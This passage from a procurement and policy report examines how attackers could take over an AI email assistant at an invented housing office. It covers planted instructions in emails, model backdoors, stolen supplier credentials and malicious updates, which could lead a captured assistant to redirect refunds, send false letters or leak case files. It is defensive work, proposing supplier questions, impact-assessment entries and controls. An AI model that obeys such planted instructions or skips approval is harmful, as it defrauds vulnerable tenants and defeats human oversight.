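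Ratings may work better as a warning when they are very poor, and stolen data on criminal websites may also be a useful warning. *Quantifying the Cost of Cyber Risk* (Stransky, 2024) covers almost 18,000 cases from Marsh McLennan's data. Of the organisations that appeared on criminal marketplaces, 8.7% had an insurance loss, compared with 3.6% of the others. Organisations with leaked credentials also had more losses, but 89% of the sample had leaked credentials, so finding them hardly distinguishes one supplier from another. Large organisations probably leave more traces and have more incidents, which could explain part of both differences.

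Bitsight's *These 14 cybersecurity analytics can help you make better cyber insurance decisions* promotes a study in which Marsh McLennan compared Bitsight's ratings with insurance losses. Bitsight sells the ratings, so the hospital study is the better guide. None of this research measured takeovers of AI systems. An external scan might find the supplier's neglected server, but it could not detect that the AI assistant follows instructions in emails from strangers.

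### The UK regulator's audits of recruitment AI

A reviewer can check the evidence behind a supplier's answers, though few buyers have the time or authority to do so. Between August 2023 and May 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited companies that develop or provide AI tools for recruitment. The companies took part voluntarily. Auditors read policies, interviewed staff and examined design documents and other records. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports that the auditors made 296 recommendations, and that the companies fully accepted 97% of them and partly accepted the rest.

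The auditors found many of the usual security measures in place. Companies generally encrypted personal data, tested changes separately from the live product, and had an independent reviewer check changes to AI code line by line. One had an outside firm carry out 20 to 25 security assessments a year. These companies could have given good answers to most questions on the College of Policing's list.

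The weaknesses lay mostly in whether anyone used or maintained the safeguards:

- Some companies automatically recorded who had opened, changed or deleted data, but did not review the records in any meaningful way. Improper access could have gone unnoticed.
- Some could not show how they changed a person's access when that person moved to another job in the company.
- Many data protection impact assessments lacked detail, and companies had rarely updated them after the tool went live. One company had not reviewed its assessments since 2019, despite several significant changes to the tool.
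- Some contracts were too vague about each party's responsibilities and security measures.
- Companies could not always show that customers had given written permission before they brought in new sub-suppliers.

The finding about unread records is the most relevant to takeover. An attacker who controls an AI system acts through its valid accounts, so the system's activity log may contain the only trace of the attack. A company that doesn't read its logs could still truthfully tell a buyer that it logs access, so the buyer would have to ask who last read the log and what they found.

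The ICO did not test how the tools responded to attackers, and it left out generative AI, so its findings do not show how easily an attacker could have taken over the tools. The audits were voluntary, and companies with something to hide had less reason to take part, so practices across the industry may be worse than the ICO found. The ICO advises recruiters to obtain evidence that a supplier's controls are in place and to keep checking throughout the contract.

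### Paperwork or pressure

Many people who fill in security questionnaires regard them as paperwork, and they have a strong case. *No Silver Bullet* describes suppliers that devote considerable resources to long questionnaires from different customers, with similar but not identical questions. *Semantic Labeling for Third-Party Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that buyers' stores of questions fill up with duplicates and inconsistent wording, so adapting a review to a particular supplier takes longer. Suppliers' sales staff also learn which answers satisfy customers. The finished form may protect the buyer's managers from blame without making an attack any harder.

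The case for questionnaires depends on whether they lead suppliers to add safeguards before answering. If enough customers ask for a safeguard and refuse to buy without it, providing it becomes cheaper than losing the sales. In a paper on lessons from cybersecurity for buying AI, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the US government requires its contractors to comply with security rules. Because so many large companies sell to the government, its cybersecurity framework has become a standard for governments and industries worldwide.

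Insurers have applied similar pressure. After ransomware attacks grew more frequent and severe from 2019, Marsh McLennan identified 12 controls and warned that businesses without them risked being refused cover. Multi-factor authentication was one, and by 2025 almost everyone had it. The threat of losing insurance very likely contributed, though other pressures, including the attacks themselves, must have too.

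A questionnaire can improve security and also end up as paperwork, often in that order. Multi-factor authentication is an example. After insurers asked about it, organisations adopted it, and the question then stopped distinguishing careful organisations from careless ones. The remedy is to drop or sharpen a question once nearly everyone can answer yes. Questions about attackers taking control of AI systems have not reached that stage, because few suppliers have had to answer them.

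Bad answers also need to have consequences for the supplier. If the housing office accepts one because it has already chosen the product, the supplier learns that the question doesn't matter. A single office may not be able to walk away, but fifty cities asking the same questions would have enough buying power to influence the supplier. Shared questions would also save the supplier from writing fifty slightly different answers.

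Checking every system thoroughly is too expensive. CSET recommends that governments match the amount of verification to the risk, use outside auditors where they lack staff, and keep the final decision for themselves. Some of the universities in *Trust, Because You Can't Verify* likewise decide how risky a tool is before choosing how closely to examine it. For takeover, the buyer should judge that risk by the system's permissions.

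### Ten questions about takeover

The ten questions below are a proposal based on the attacks and gaps described so far. They supplement an ordinary security review. A buyer should put them to somebody who understands how the product works, preferably in a conversation, because the buyer will often learn more from a follow-up question than from a written answer. A supplier may have good reason to withhold a full list of successful attacks, but it can usually show the results under a confidentiality agreement.

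The buyer must answer part of the second question. The supplier can list the permissions its product requests, but only the housing office can see which ones its accounts have. If the two lists differ, somebody has granted access the product does not need, or the supplier does not fully understand its product. The office should resolve the difference before it relies on any of the other answers.

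| Question | Evidence that a good answer needs | Sign of a weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What material written by outsiders does the system read, and what can that material cause it to do? | A list of every such source, such as emails, attachments and web pages, with the actions that each can trigger | "Our filters stop prompt injection" |
| 2. What can the system's accounts and tools read, change or send, and which permissions can we remove? | A complete list that matches the settings in the buyer's own systems | A description of what the product is for |
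| 3. How often do attacks succeed against this product, with tools like the ones we will use? | A dated test report that gives the model version, the number of attempts and whether attackers could adapt | One percentage, or a figure for the model alone |
| 4. Which actions need a person's approval or have limits that the model cannot override? | A demonstration in which the model requests a forbidden action and other software refuses it | The limit exists only as a sentence in the standing instructions |
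| 5. Where do you keep the credentials that open our systems, and could copies appear in logs or transcripts? | A record of who can use them, the network addresses from which they work, and the result of a search for stray copies | "Everything is encrypted" |
| 6. Who can change the model, the standing instructions or the tools, and when would we hear about it? | Records of recent changes that show a second person's approval, and the notices that customers received | A policy with no record of anyone following it |
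| 7. Which companies, models and software does the product depend on? | A dated component list, and an account of how the supplier checked it after a recent incident such as the LiteLLM attack | The name of the cloud host and nothing else |
| 8. How would you notice an attacker who was using our system's valid accounts? | Examples of alerts, the name of the team that reads the logs, and the results of a rehearsal | Logs that nobody has reviewed |
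| 9. How many attempted and successful attacks did you see last year, and how soon did you tell customers? | Counts with an explanation of how the supplier detects attacks, and a timeline for each serious incident | "We have never had an incident", with no account of how the supplier would know |
| 10. If we suspected a takeover at two in the morning, who could stop the system, and how quickly? | A switch that the buyer can test, an out-of-hours contact and the time taken in the last drill | A link to the support desk |

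## How impact assessments should include takeover

If the supplier answered all ten questions well, the housing office would know how somebody might seize its assistant and what that person could then do. The office would still have to work out, in an impact assessment, what a takeover would mean for a tenant who needs a refund to buy food, or for one who receives a false letter about rent arrears. The main assessment forms have room for this, but an assessor could complete any of them without describing a takeover.

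### The data protection impact assessment

Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it handles personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The UK kept this rule after leaving the EU. The organisation must describe what it will do with the data, consider whether that is necessary and proportionate, assess "the risks to the rights and freedoms of data subjects" (the people the data describes), and set out its safeguards, including security measures.

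This wording does not limit the risks to the organisation's own mistakes. In 2017 Europe's data protection authorities agreed guidelines under which assessors consider what would happen to people if somebody gained illegitimate access to their data, altered it or made it disappear. This form of assessment comes closest, among the main ones, to covering hostile use. At the housing office, it would cover a stranger who copies case files and a thief who changes account numbers.

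A false letter is harder to classify as access, alteration or loss. An attacker who gets the assistant to draft a rent demand with the wrong account number may not have seen, altered or deleted anything in the tenant's records. The letter does harm because the tenant trusts the office. A lawyer could argue that the assistant misused the tenant's name and address to write it, but an assessor working through those three categories would have little reason to think of letters.

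### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

The EU's AI Act adds a requirement to assess effects on people's fundamental rights. It covers most of the kinds of high-risk system listed in Annex III when the deployer is a public body or a private company that provides public services. It also applies to anyone who uses AI to score people's credit or price their life or health insurance.

These organisations must comply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's November 2026 announcement, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The rules for Annex III systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers update, attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European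 Union, 2026), appeared in July.

Under the amended text of *Article 27*, the deployer has to describe six things before it first uses the system:

- the processes in which it will use the system "in line with its intended purpose"
- how long and how often it will use the system
- the kinds of people whom this use is likely to affect
- the "specific risks of harm" to those people
- the arrangements for human oversight
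- what it will do if a risk materialises, including how people can complain

A deployer can include takeover under the item on risks of harm, though nothing expressly requires it. The words "in line with its intended purpose" refer to normal use, which an attacker would depart from, but they apply only to the description of the deployer's processes.

Assessors should also learn about attacks from the supplier's disclosures under Article 13 of the Act, which the deployer has to take into account. In the wording reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection company, these disclosures include the level of cybersecurity that testing has confirmed and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. To comply, a supplier would have to disclose a known weakness to planted instructions. An assessor who received that disclosure and still wrote only about errors would have to justify the omission.

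Article 27 also lets a deployer rely, in similar cases, on an assessment that the supplier has already carried out. This works poorly for takeover, because each customer sets its own permissions. Reusing material from the data protection assessment is more useful. The earlier wording, which the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* page reproduces, required the rights assessment to "complement" the data protection assessment where the two overlapped. The amended wording lets deployers copy or cross-refer to the relevant parts. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page form from Catalonia, puts both assessments in one document. Such reuse saves work, but if the data protection assessment has overlooked false letters, the rights assessment will probably overlook them too.

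Deployers will have to complete an official template and send it to the market surveillance authority. The draft template follows the structure of Article 27 and is open for comment until 15 January 2027. If the final version included a question about takeover, every organisation with this duty would have to answer it.

It might not apply to the housing office, even if the office were in an EU city. The law classifies systems largely by their purpose, not by their permissions. The assistant answers emails and updates bank details but doesn't decide who is entitled to housing or benefits, so it would probably not count as high-risk.

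### Canada's questionnaire and the international standard

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment when they automate administrative decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes an online questionnaire that assigns each project one of four impact levels, using 65 questions about risks and 41 about safeguards.

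*Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes a risk question about attackers. Officials must state whether the system could be at heightened risk of being an "exploitation target for malicious actors", with fraud as the example. They answer yes or no, with no space to explain. When they rate the effect on people's economic interests, however, they choose from four levels and must describe their reasons. A department could truthfully answer yes to the question about attackers without considering what attackers would do or whom they would hurt.

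Officials who don't know the answer to a question must select the lowest-scoring option. For the question about attackers, that option is presumably "no", so a department that has never thought about attackers gets the same score as one that has good reason to rule them out.

Another question is about the process for granting, monitoring and revoking people's access to the system, but an attacker cares more about what the system itself can reach. Officials do have to state whether it connects to other computer systems, but again only with a yes or no.

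The questionnaire covers consequences much better. Officials rate how reversible the effects are and how long they could last, and identify the clients who would suffer most, all of which an assessor needs to know about a takeover. But the questions on reversibility and duration ask only about effects "resulting from the decision", and a false letter does not result from a decision by the department.

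ISO/IEC 42005:2025, an international standard on AI impact assessment, offers voluntary guidance on assessing how a system's intended and foreseeable applications could affect individuals and society. "Foreseeable" is as open to interpretation here as in the AI Act's definition of misuse, so an organisation can follow the standard with a thorough entry on takeover or none at all.

### What assessors learn from worked examples

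People who have never written an impact assessment tend to copy examples. *Responsible AI in Recruitment* contains 14 worked examples and an annex on the risks of ten kinds of recruitment tool. These cover bias, accessibility, inaccurate output, confusing recommendations and software bugs, but not attackers. The guide's warnings about "misuse" refer to employees who misunderstand a tool or use it for extra tasks.

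In one example, an organisation that wants a chatbot for job applicants finds that visually impaired applicants may struggle with text, so it buys one that can read its answers aloud and checks during a pilot that this works. The assessors could have treated a takeover in the same way, by identifying a specific group, finding out what would go wrong for them and changing the product. An attacker who controlled the chatbot could tell applicants that they had got the job and ask for their bank details. Applicants who badly need work would be the most likely to comply.

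The guide has good reason to concentrate on discrimination, since it is written for non-specialists and discrimination is a serious and well-documented problem in recruitment. It also lists "safety, security and robustness" among the principles that an impact assessment serves. But readers who imitate its examples will produce assessments that assume everyone is honest and so leave out attackers.

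### The argument for an entry on takeover

The case for including takeover in the impact assessment has four premises:

1. When somebody captures an AI system, much of the harm falls on the people it serves or makes decisions about.
2. Those people did not choose the supplier, usually cannot inspect its safeguards and often cannot go elsewhere.
3. A security review counts mainly the buyer's losses.
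4. The impact assessment is where the buyer accounts for harm to other people.
5. Therefore, unless the impact assessment has an entry on takeover, the buyer will probably approve the system without weighing that harm.

A buyer might respond to the first premise by promising to compensate everyone. The housing office could pay each stolen refund again. The office would then bear the financial loss, but a tenant repaid after three weeks would still have spent those weeks without the money.

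The second premise explains why it matters who is harmed. An organisation may risk its own money, but when it accepts a risk on behalf of tenants who can't switch to another city's housing office to get a safer assistant, it owes them an explanation of why that risk is reasonable.

The third premise is a generalisation about how organisations behave. An invented scenario from NCSC-IE illustrates it. A criminal captures a tax authority's AI agents, makes them pay fraudulent refunds and copies taxpayers' data. The agents also misclassify legitimate tax returns. NCSC-IE lists the government's lost revenue first, then extra work, legal exposure, lost public trust and disruption. Citizens come last, and only because their data was exposed. The list omits the honest taxpayers whose returns the agents misclassified, although some of them might wait months for money or face an investigation.

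NCSC-IE does better in a scenario about a hospital system, where it mentions the danger to patients before the lawsuits and penalties. So security specialists can consider harm to other people, especially physical harm. If a buyer's security reviewers always did so, the buyer could put the analysis in their report instead, as long as whoever approves the purchase reads it.

### Three objections

No assessment can list every hostile use of a system, but assessors can choose the most important ones, as they already do with accidents. An attacker is also limited to what the system can reach, which for the housing office's assistant means four permissions and the trust of the people who read its drafts. Safeguards apply to permissions, so they also protect against uses that nobody listed. If a caseworker phones the tenant before a new bank account takes effect, the call stops both a thief and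 an angry neighbour who wants to cause trouble.

This answer is weaker for an assistant that can use an employee's entire mailbox, files and web browser, because five purposes would cover only a small part of what an attacker could do with it. An assessor who can't produce a sensible short list should conclude that the permissions are too broad.

The entry partly duplicates the security review, and security staff may object to that. Both documents need the same list of permissions and test results, so the office should compile these once and refer to them in both places. But the assessor uses them to answer a different question. A security reviewer would probably count the office's case files as several thousand confidential records. An assessor who knows the tenants might realise that thirty of those files contain the addresses of people hiding from violent former partners and need different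 treatment. In a small office, one person may do both jobs, which is fine if they ask both questions.

Publication is the hardest problem. Canadian departments must publish the final results of their assessments, and openness is one of the main reasons for doing them. But if the housing office disclosed that nobody checks changes of bank account, it would be telling thieves about a weakness they could exploit.

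The office can publish some parts of the entry and restrict others. The published part should state who could be harmed, what the office will do for them and how to report a problem. Thieves can already guess that an assistant that updates refund details can change bank accounts. Publication can also help prevent fraud, because a tenant who has read that the office never announces a new account for rent by email is harder to fool. Alarm thresholds, test results and unresolved gaps belong in a restricted annex for regulators and the people who approve the system. Thieves who knew that an alarm goes off at the eleventh account change in an hour, which they can't guess, would stop at ten.

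If the office can't publish even a general description without inviting attacks, it should fix the weakness before switching the system on.

### A procedure for writing the entry

1. **Start from the permissions.** List what the system's accounts and tools can read, change or send, taking the list from the accounts themselves and not from the supplier's description. Add anything that people or machines do because they trust the system's output.
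2. **Choose three to five attacker purposes.** For each permission, consider what a thief would want from it, and then somebody with a grudge. One of NCSC-IE's scenarios has a disgruntled employee who distorts an electricity company's forecasts and causes power shortages, with no money involved. Keep the purposes that would do the most harm, and prefer ones that hurt different people or need different safeguards.
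3. **Name who is harmed and whether the harm can be undone.** Include people who never use the service, such as relatives mentioned in a file. Canada's four options are useful here: reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse and irreversible.
4. **Record the safeguards and the residual risk.** Count only safeguards that would still work while an attacker was directing the system. An instruction telling the assistant to be careful with bank details doesn't qualify. Describe what could still go wrong, and name the manager who accepts it.
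5. **Set the events that reopen the assessment.** Assign someone to watch for them.

At the third step, a team can rate the harm to each right separately instead of combining everything into one score. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) advises EU-funded researchers on a method that does this. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the method has four levels of likelihood and of severity for each right, with no numerical scores and no averaging across rights. The advice is not official EU guidance, but it suits takeover well because averaging would let a mild inconvenience to 2,000 tenants hide a mortal danger to one. The team can still score the risk for its register, as long as the entry also shows each harm separately.

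The fifth step needs to go beyond the existing rules. Canadian departments review their assessments on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change, and Article 27 requires an update when the deployer considers that one of the six items is out of date. Events outside the buyer's organisation, such as a successful attack on another customer, should also trigger a review.

### The housing office's entry

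In this invented entry, the office has decided to keep the bank-account update but to add several safeguards before the assistant goes live.

An attacker who took control of the assistant could read the shared mailbox and case files, save draft replies and request changes to the bank accounts on refund records. The attacker could also exploit people's trust, because caseworkers tend to trust the assistant's drafts and tenants trust letters from the office.

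| Attacker's purpose | Who is harmed | Can the harm be undone? | Safeguards | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing refunds | Tenants who are due a refund, especially those who need it for food | Likely reversible. The office can pay again within five working days, but some tenants will have gone short | A caseworker phones the tenant, on the number already on file, before a new account takes effect | Busy caseworkers may skip calls. The office could lose about 40 refunds, or £24,000 |
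| Sending false letters | Any tenant who receives one, including tenants who are not due a refund | Difficult to reverse. A tenant who pays a thief may never recover the money and may fall behind on the real rent | Software holds back any draft with an account or phone number that is not the office's own | A letter can do harm without a number, for instance by telling a tenant to move out |
| Finding one person | A tenant hiding from a violent former partner, and any children | Irreversible. The tenant may have to move again, and could be injured or killed | The office removes these tenants' files from the assistant's reach, and caseworkers answer their emails themselves | Staff may fail to mark a file, or an address may appear in an old email |
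| Copying many case files | All tenants, and relatives whose health or finances the files mention | Irreversible, because nobody can make the information secret again | The assistant can open only the file of the tenant whose email it is reading. The mailbox does not load images | Someone who steals the supplier's credentials could get round the first limit |

**Who accepts the residual risk.** The head of housing accepts it for twelve months, after reading the restricted annex.

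**What reopens the entry.** The office will reassess if any of these things happens:

- Somebody gives the assistant a new permission or removes a safeguard.
- The supplier changes the model or starts using a new sub-supplier.
- The supplier, or another of its customers, reports a successful attack.
- A national agency warns of a change in attackers' behaviour.
- A tenant reports a letter that the office cannot explain.
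- Twelve months pass.

The design changed because of the third row. A security review could have approved the assistant's access to every case file on the grounds that the supplier encrypts them. After someone wrote down what one leaked address could lead to, the office could see that letting the assistant handle those thirty tenants' emails saved very little work relative to the risk.

The office's own policy can affect whether the harm from the false letters is reversible. Suppose thirty tenants follow a letter from the office's genuine address and pay a month's rent into a thief's account. If the office treats the rent as unpaid, some of them could face eviction. If it decides in advance to count those payments as rent received, the loss falls on the office, which approved the assistant and can better afford it. The tenants' harm would then be largely reversible, and the office would have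 a stronger financial reason to check drafts properly.

The office also has to find everyone who received a false letter, including those who have not complained. Caseworkers send the assistant's drafts from the shared mailbox, so staff can search the sent messages for the false account number or a distinctive phrase. They should then phone the recipients, since a tenant who has received a convincing fake has no reason to believe another email.

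The entry should give a phone number, answered by a person, that tenants can call to report a suspicious letter. If they reply to the letter instead, the assistant will read the message and draft the answer. If an attacker still controls the assistant, a tenant who asks whether the new account number is genuine could get a reply confirming that it is, unless a caseworker notices. The office should print the phone number on rent statements before anything goes wrong.

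## Dividing responsibility and limiting the damage

The safeguards in the housing office's entry depend on several organisations. The office can have its caseworkers phone tenants, but only the supplier can build the software that holds back suspicious drafts, and only the model company can train the model to resist planted instructions. If nobody writes down who is responsible for each safeguard, each organisation may assume that another is handling it.

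### Who can act on each weakness

| Weakness | Who can fix the cause | What the buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The model follows instructions in an email | The model maker can train it to resist, and the supplier can keep outside text away from decisions. Neither can guarantee success | Limit what the assistant may read and change |
| The model has a backdoor | The model maker, by controlling its training data | Limit permissions and require approval outside the model |
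| A thief steals the supplier's credentials | The supplier | Accept them only from known network addresses, and cancel them quickly |
| An update or add-on is malicious | Whoever publishes it, and the supplier that installs it | Very little, if the supplier updates the product centrally |
| A supplier's employee improperly changes the standing instructions | The supplier | Ask for notice of changes and watch for odd behaviour |
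| The system has more access than it needs | The buyer, if the product works with less | Remove the access |

Most of the causes lie with the model maker or the supplier. The buyer can often limit the damage, but it can do this well only if it knows about the causes. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) therefore requires developers who find a threat they cannot resolve to tell the organisations that deploy the system, which must then tell its users. The message should describe the possible impact and recommend what to do. The housing office, for example, would hear from its supplier before signing the contract that an email might misdirect the assistant.

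### Whether the duty belongs with suppliers or buyers

One argument for putting the duty on suppliers is that they can see more attacks. A supplier with 500 customers sees attacks on all of them, while a housing office sees only its own mailbox and may not recognise an attack there. The supplier can also repair a flaw once for everybody. A £200,000 redesign would cost £400 per customer, whereas no customer could make the repair alone, because none of them has the code. A supplier that loses nothing when an attack succeeds has little reason to spend the £200,000. Liability law often places a duty on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply, and for a flaw in the product that is nearly always the supplier.

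The argument for holding buyers responsible starts with the permissions they grant. The office knows that thirty of its case files contain the addresses of people in hiding, which the supplier doesn't, and it chose to connect those files. Each extra permission also saves the office staff time, so it will tend to grant too many if somebody else pays for the harm. And since prompt injection may never be fully preventable, a supplier that had to pay for every successful attack would either stop offering useful features or charge careful customers for the risks that careless ones take.

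Much of this is compatible, since the supplier can have a duty to repair its code while the buyer has a duty to limit permissions. The remaining disagreement is about who is responsible for permissions the buyer grants because the product won't work without them, and for losses that occur even when both sides have met their duties.

Responsibility for a permission should depend on whether the buyer could have refused it and still had a working product. Suppose the assistant works only if it can search every case file. The office formally granted that access, but its only alternative was not to buy. The supplier should answer for the access because it designed the product to need it. If the assistant would work just as well with one file at a time, and the office granted access to the rest for convenience, the office should answer for that extra access.

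That test doesn't settle who pays when the supplier disclosed the weakness, the office kept permissions narrow, and an attacker still got £24,000 of refunds past busy caseworkers. Neither side was careless, so the contract has to specify who bears the loss. Whatever its terms, the office should repay the tenants first and recover money from the supplier afterwards, because the tenants weren't party to the contract.

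Model makers have argued for a different dividing line. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes Bruce Andrews of the chip company Nvidia, who told a US government consultation that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Nvidia also publishes models, so it would benefit from this rule. The principle makes sense for confidentiality, because a company that never receives a customer's data can't leak it. It works less well for takeover. A software library such as LiteLLM runs on its users' own computers, so a malicious release could steal their credentials even if the maintainers never handle anybody's data. The developer of a model with a backdoor need not see any customer's data either.

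### What the rules require

Only some of the rules on AI security are binding, and the strictest of them are not yet in force.

| Rule | Legal force | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 15, 25 and 26 | Binding law for high-risk systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products |
| UK code of practice | Voluntary | Published 31 January 2025 |
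| European standard EN 304 223 | Voluntary, unless a contract or law requires it | Announced 14 January 2026 |
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Advice from six national agencies | Published May 2026 |
| US General Services Administration's AI clause | Binding on companies whose contracts contain it | Effective 19 October 2026 |

#### The EU AI Act

In the Act's 2024 wording, three articles divide the work on a high-risk system:

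- **Article 15** covers design. The provider's duty to make the system resist outsiders includes, where appropriate, measures against poisoned training data, tampered components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article does not name prompt injection, though an email that misdirects an assistant arguably fits the last description.
- **Article 25** covers the supply chain. The provider must have a written agreement with the companies that supply its components, setting out the information, technical access and help it needs from them. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models, so the exemption would usually cover software like Ray and LiteLLM.
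- **Article 26** covers the deployer. It must follow the instructions for use, give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must tell the provider and suspend use. It must also keep the system's automatic logs, where it controls them, for at least six months.

Six months is a short time to keep logs, since breaches in IBM's study took 247 days on average to identify and contain. A deployer that kept logs only for the legal minimum could find that it had deleted the record of how an attacker got in.

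Under Article 25, buyers can also take on a provider's duties without meaning to. A deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If a housing office in an EU city began using its email assistant to decide who qualifies for benefits, the office could become responsible for the product's design, even though it has never seen the code.

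Suppliers also lack an agreed way to show that they comply with Article 15. The Act presumes that a system meets its requirements if it follows "harmonised" standards, which the EU requests and lists in its Official Journal. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, while the others were still in development. Until a cybersecurity standard appears, buyers should ask any supplier that calls its product's security "AI Act compliant" what it measured the product against.

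#### The UK code and the European standard

The UK government wrote its code partly as a draft for an international standard, and ETSI turned it into one. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces EN 304 223 to the code and to earlier guidelines from the UK and US cyber agencies. The standard's 13 principles cover an AI system from design to the end of its life. It is not one of the AI Act's harmonised standards, and the catalogue entry in *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), from Estonia's standards body, EVS, links it to no directive or regulation. A supplier that follows the standard has evidence of good practice but no legal presumption that it complies with the Act.

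The code distinguishes what organisations "shall" do to comply from what they "should" do, and the difference matters to buyers:

| "Shall" | "Should" |
|---|---|
| Grant only the permissions the system needs, and assess their risk | Keep a record of changes to the standing instructions |
| Tell users before updating a model | Share the results of security tests with the organisation deploying the system |
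| Test the system before deployment | Be able to restore a version known to be good |
| Log what the system and its users do | Analyse those logs for signs of attack |
| Provide security updates where possible | Help users and other affected people during an incident, on terms agreed in a contract |

A supplier could therefore meet every requirement in the code without sharing its test results or ever reading its logs. A buyer that wants the items in the second column has to put them in the contract. Under the code, a company that sells AI products without developing or deploying them is unlikely to be in scope, so a city that buys through a reseller needs commitments from the company that develops or deploys the product.

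#### The agencies' guidance and the US clause

In the agentic AI guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners, the design advice is aimed mainly at developers, the development advice at developers and vendors, and the deployment and operation advice at vendors and operators. The guidance is not binding, but a buyer that ignored it might find that hard to explain after an attack. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the main points in July, advising organisations to start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before giving an agent more freedom or privileges.

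The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, has gone further by putting duties into contracts. It issued its clause as a "class deviation", which makes it policy immediately, with formal rulemaking to follow. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the clause covers purchases of chatbots, agents and other products built on large language models when government data passes through them. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including those users accept with a click. Contractors must report material violations of the clause within 72 hours.

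Under other terms that Will describes, the government may run automated tests on the model, including for safety, and may suspend its use at any time. An earlier draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. Contractors must report within seven days any change that materially weakens a model's safeguards or performance. Subcontractors have duties under the clause only if they handle government data, which is close to what Nvidia had asked for.

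The right to suspend is the clause's best protection against takeover, because the agency can use it without first proving that anything is wrong. The notice period is weaker protection, because the change to Grok's instructions and the copying of Cloudflare's support cases were both over within hours, and a notice a week later would mostly help with the clean-up. The clause doesn't bind a city's suppliers, but a city could copy its wording.

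### Safeguards against a captured system

While an attacker is directing an AI system, the safeguards that still work are those built into other software, kept on paper or carried out by staff.

#### Fewer permissions

An attacker can't use a permission that the office has removed, and the office can often limit the permissions it can't remove. Suppose tenants normally make about ten bank account changes a day, and the refund database accepts no more than twenty a day from the assistant's account. With an average refund of £600, an attacker could redirect at most about £12,000 a day, instead of £1.2 million in one night.

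The software also has to check permissions for each request when the system makes it. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a hypothetical customer-support system that checks its permissions only at startup and then relies on the stored answer. An attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component, uses the old approvals to manage customers' accounts, and moves on to billing and refunds. The agencies also say that an agent should never be able to change its own privileges.

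The assistant's permissions tend to grow, because staff notice at once when it can't do something but don't notice when it can do too much. So somebody has to compare its accounts' permissions with the approved list every few months.

#### Short-lived credentials

The agencies recommend replacing permanent passwords and keys with credentials that expire when a job is finished, and issuing credentials for serious actions only when the system needs them. An expired credential in an old log is useless to an attacker, but the one the attacker found in Cursor's traces still worked.

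This safeguard protects against stolen copies of a credential, but not against an attacker who directs the assistant, because the assistant will receive a fresh credential for each task and use it as the attacker wants. It also doesn't help if the thief can break into the system that issues the credentials. The supplier has to build this feature, so the office should find out before buying whether the product supports it.

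#### Human approval of serious actions

Approval puts a person between the attacker's instruction and its effect, and it greatly lowered the housing office's risk score. The agencies insist that designers or operators, not the AI, decide which actions need approval. If the AI decided, an attacker could tell it that a change was too minor to need approval.

The person approving the change needs information that the attacker can't control. If the assistant writes the summary on the approval screen, a captured assistant can write a reassuring one. The screen should instead show facts from the records: the old account, the new account, the tenant's original email, and whether the new account already appears on anyone else's file.

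The main limit of human approval is that people approve requests without reading them. A caseworker who handles 50 requests a week and sees one false request every two years will approve about 5,200 genuine ones in between. Few people would still be reading carefully by then. The agencies recommend approval but give no figures on how often approvers miss a bad request, so the office has to measure this itself.

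The office can measure how often staff catch bad requests by slipping in test requests that look real but can't move money. If staff catch 18 out of 20, the catch rate is 90%, though with so few tests the true rate could be from about 68% to 99%. The office should tell staff that such tests happen, and respond to a poor result by reducing the number of approvals they handle before it blames anyone. Requiring caseworkers to phone the tenant also helps, because a conversation takes more attention than clicking "approve".

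#### Logs the supplier cannot alter

The office can use logs to work out which refunds to freeze and which tenants to phone, though logs don't stop an attack. The office's refund database and mailbox should keep their own records of what the assistant's account does, somewhere neither the assistant nor the supplier can write to, so that an intruder at the supplier can't erase them. Cloudflare relied on its own logs in this way after the Drift breach. The agencies similarly advise keeping agents away from logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete one.

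The office still needs the supplier's logs, because only they show which email the assistant was reading when it requested a change. The contract should let the office get them quickly.

Nobody can read all of an AI agent's logs, which the agencies warn are large and repetitive. The office would do better to set a few alarms, such as one that goes off when the same new account appears on two tenants' records, or when someone logs in from an unfamiliar network address. It must also keep credentials out of the logs.

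#### A tested way to switch off

Closing the assistant's window does not shut out an attacker who holds its credentials. A full shutdown at the housing office would go like this:

1. The office disables the assistant's accounts in its own mailbox, case-file and refund systems. This works even if the supplier isn't answering the phone.
2. It cancels the tokens the supplier holds, because some systems keep accepting an existing token after somebody disables the account.
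3. It freezes every refund whose bank details have changed since the last date it trusts.
4. The supplier stops the assistant, preserves the logs and checks whether other customers are affected.
5. Before a restart, the supplier restores a version known to be good, including the standing instructions and any memory of earlier tasks, and the office issues new credentials.

The last step matters because a planted instruction could survive a restart if the assistant had saved it in memory.

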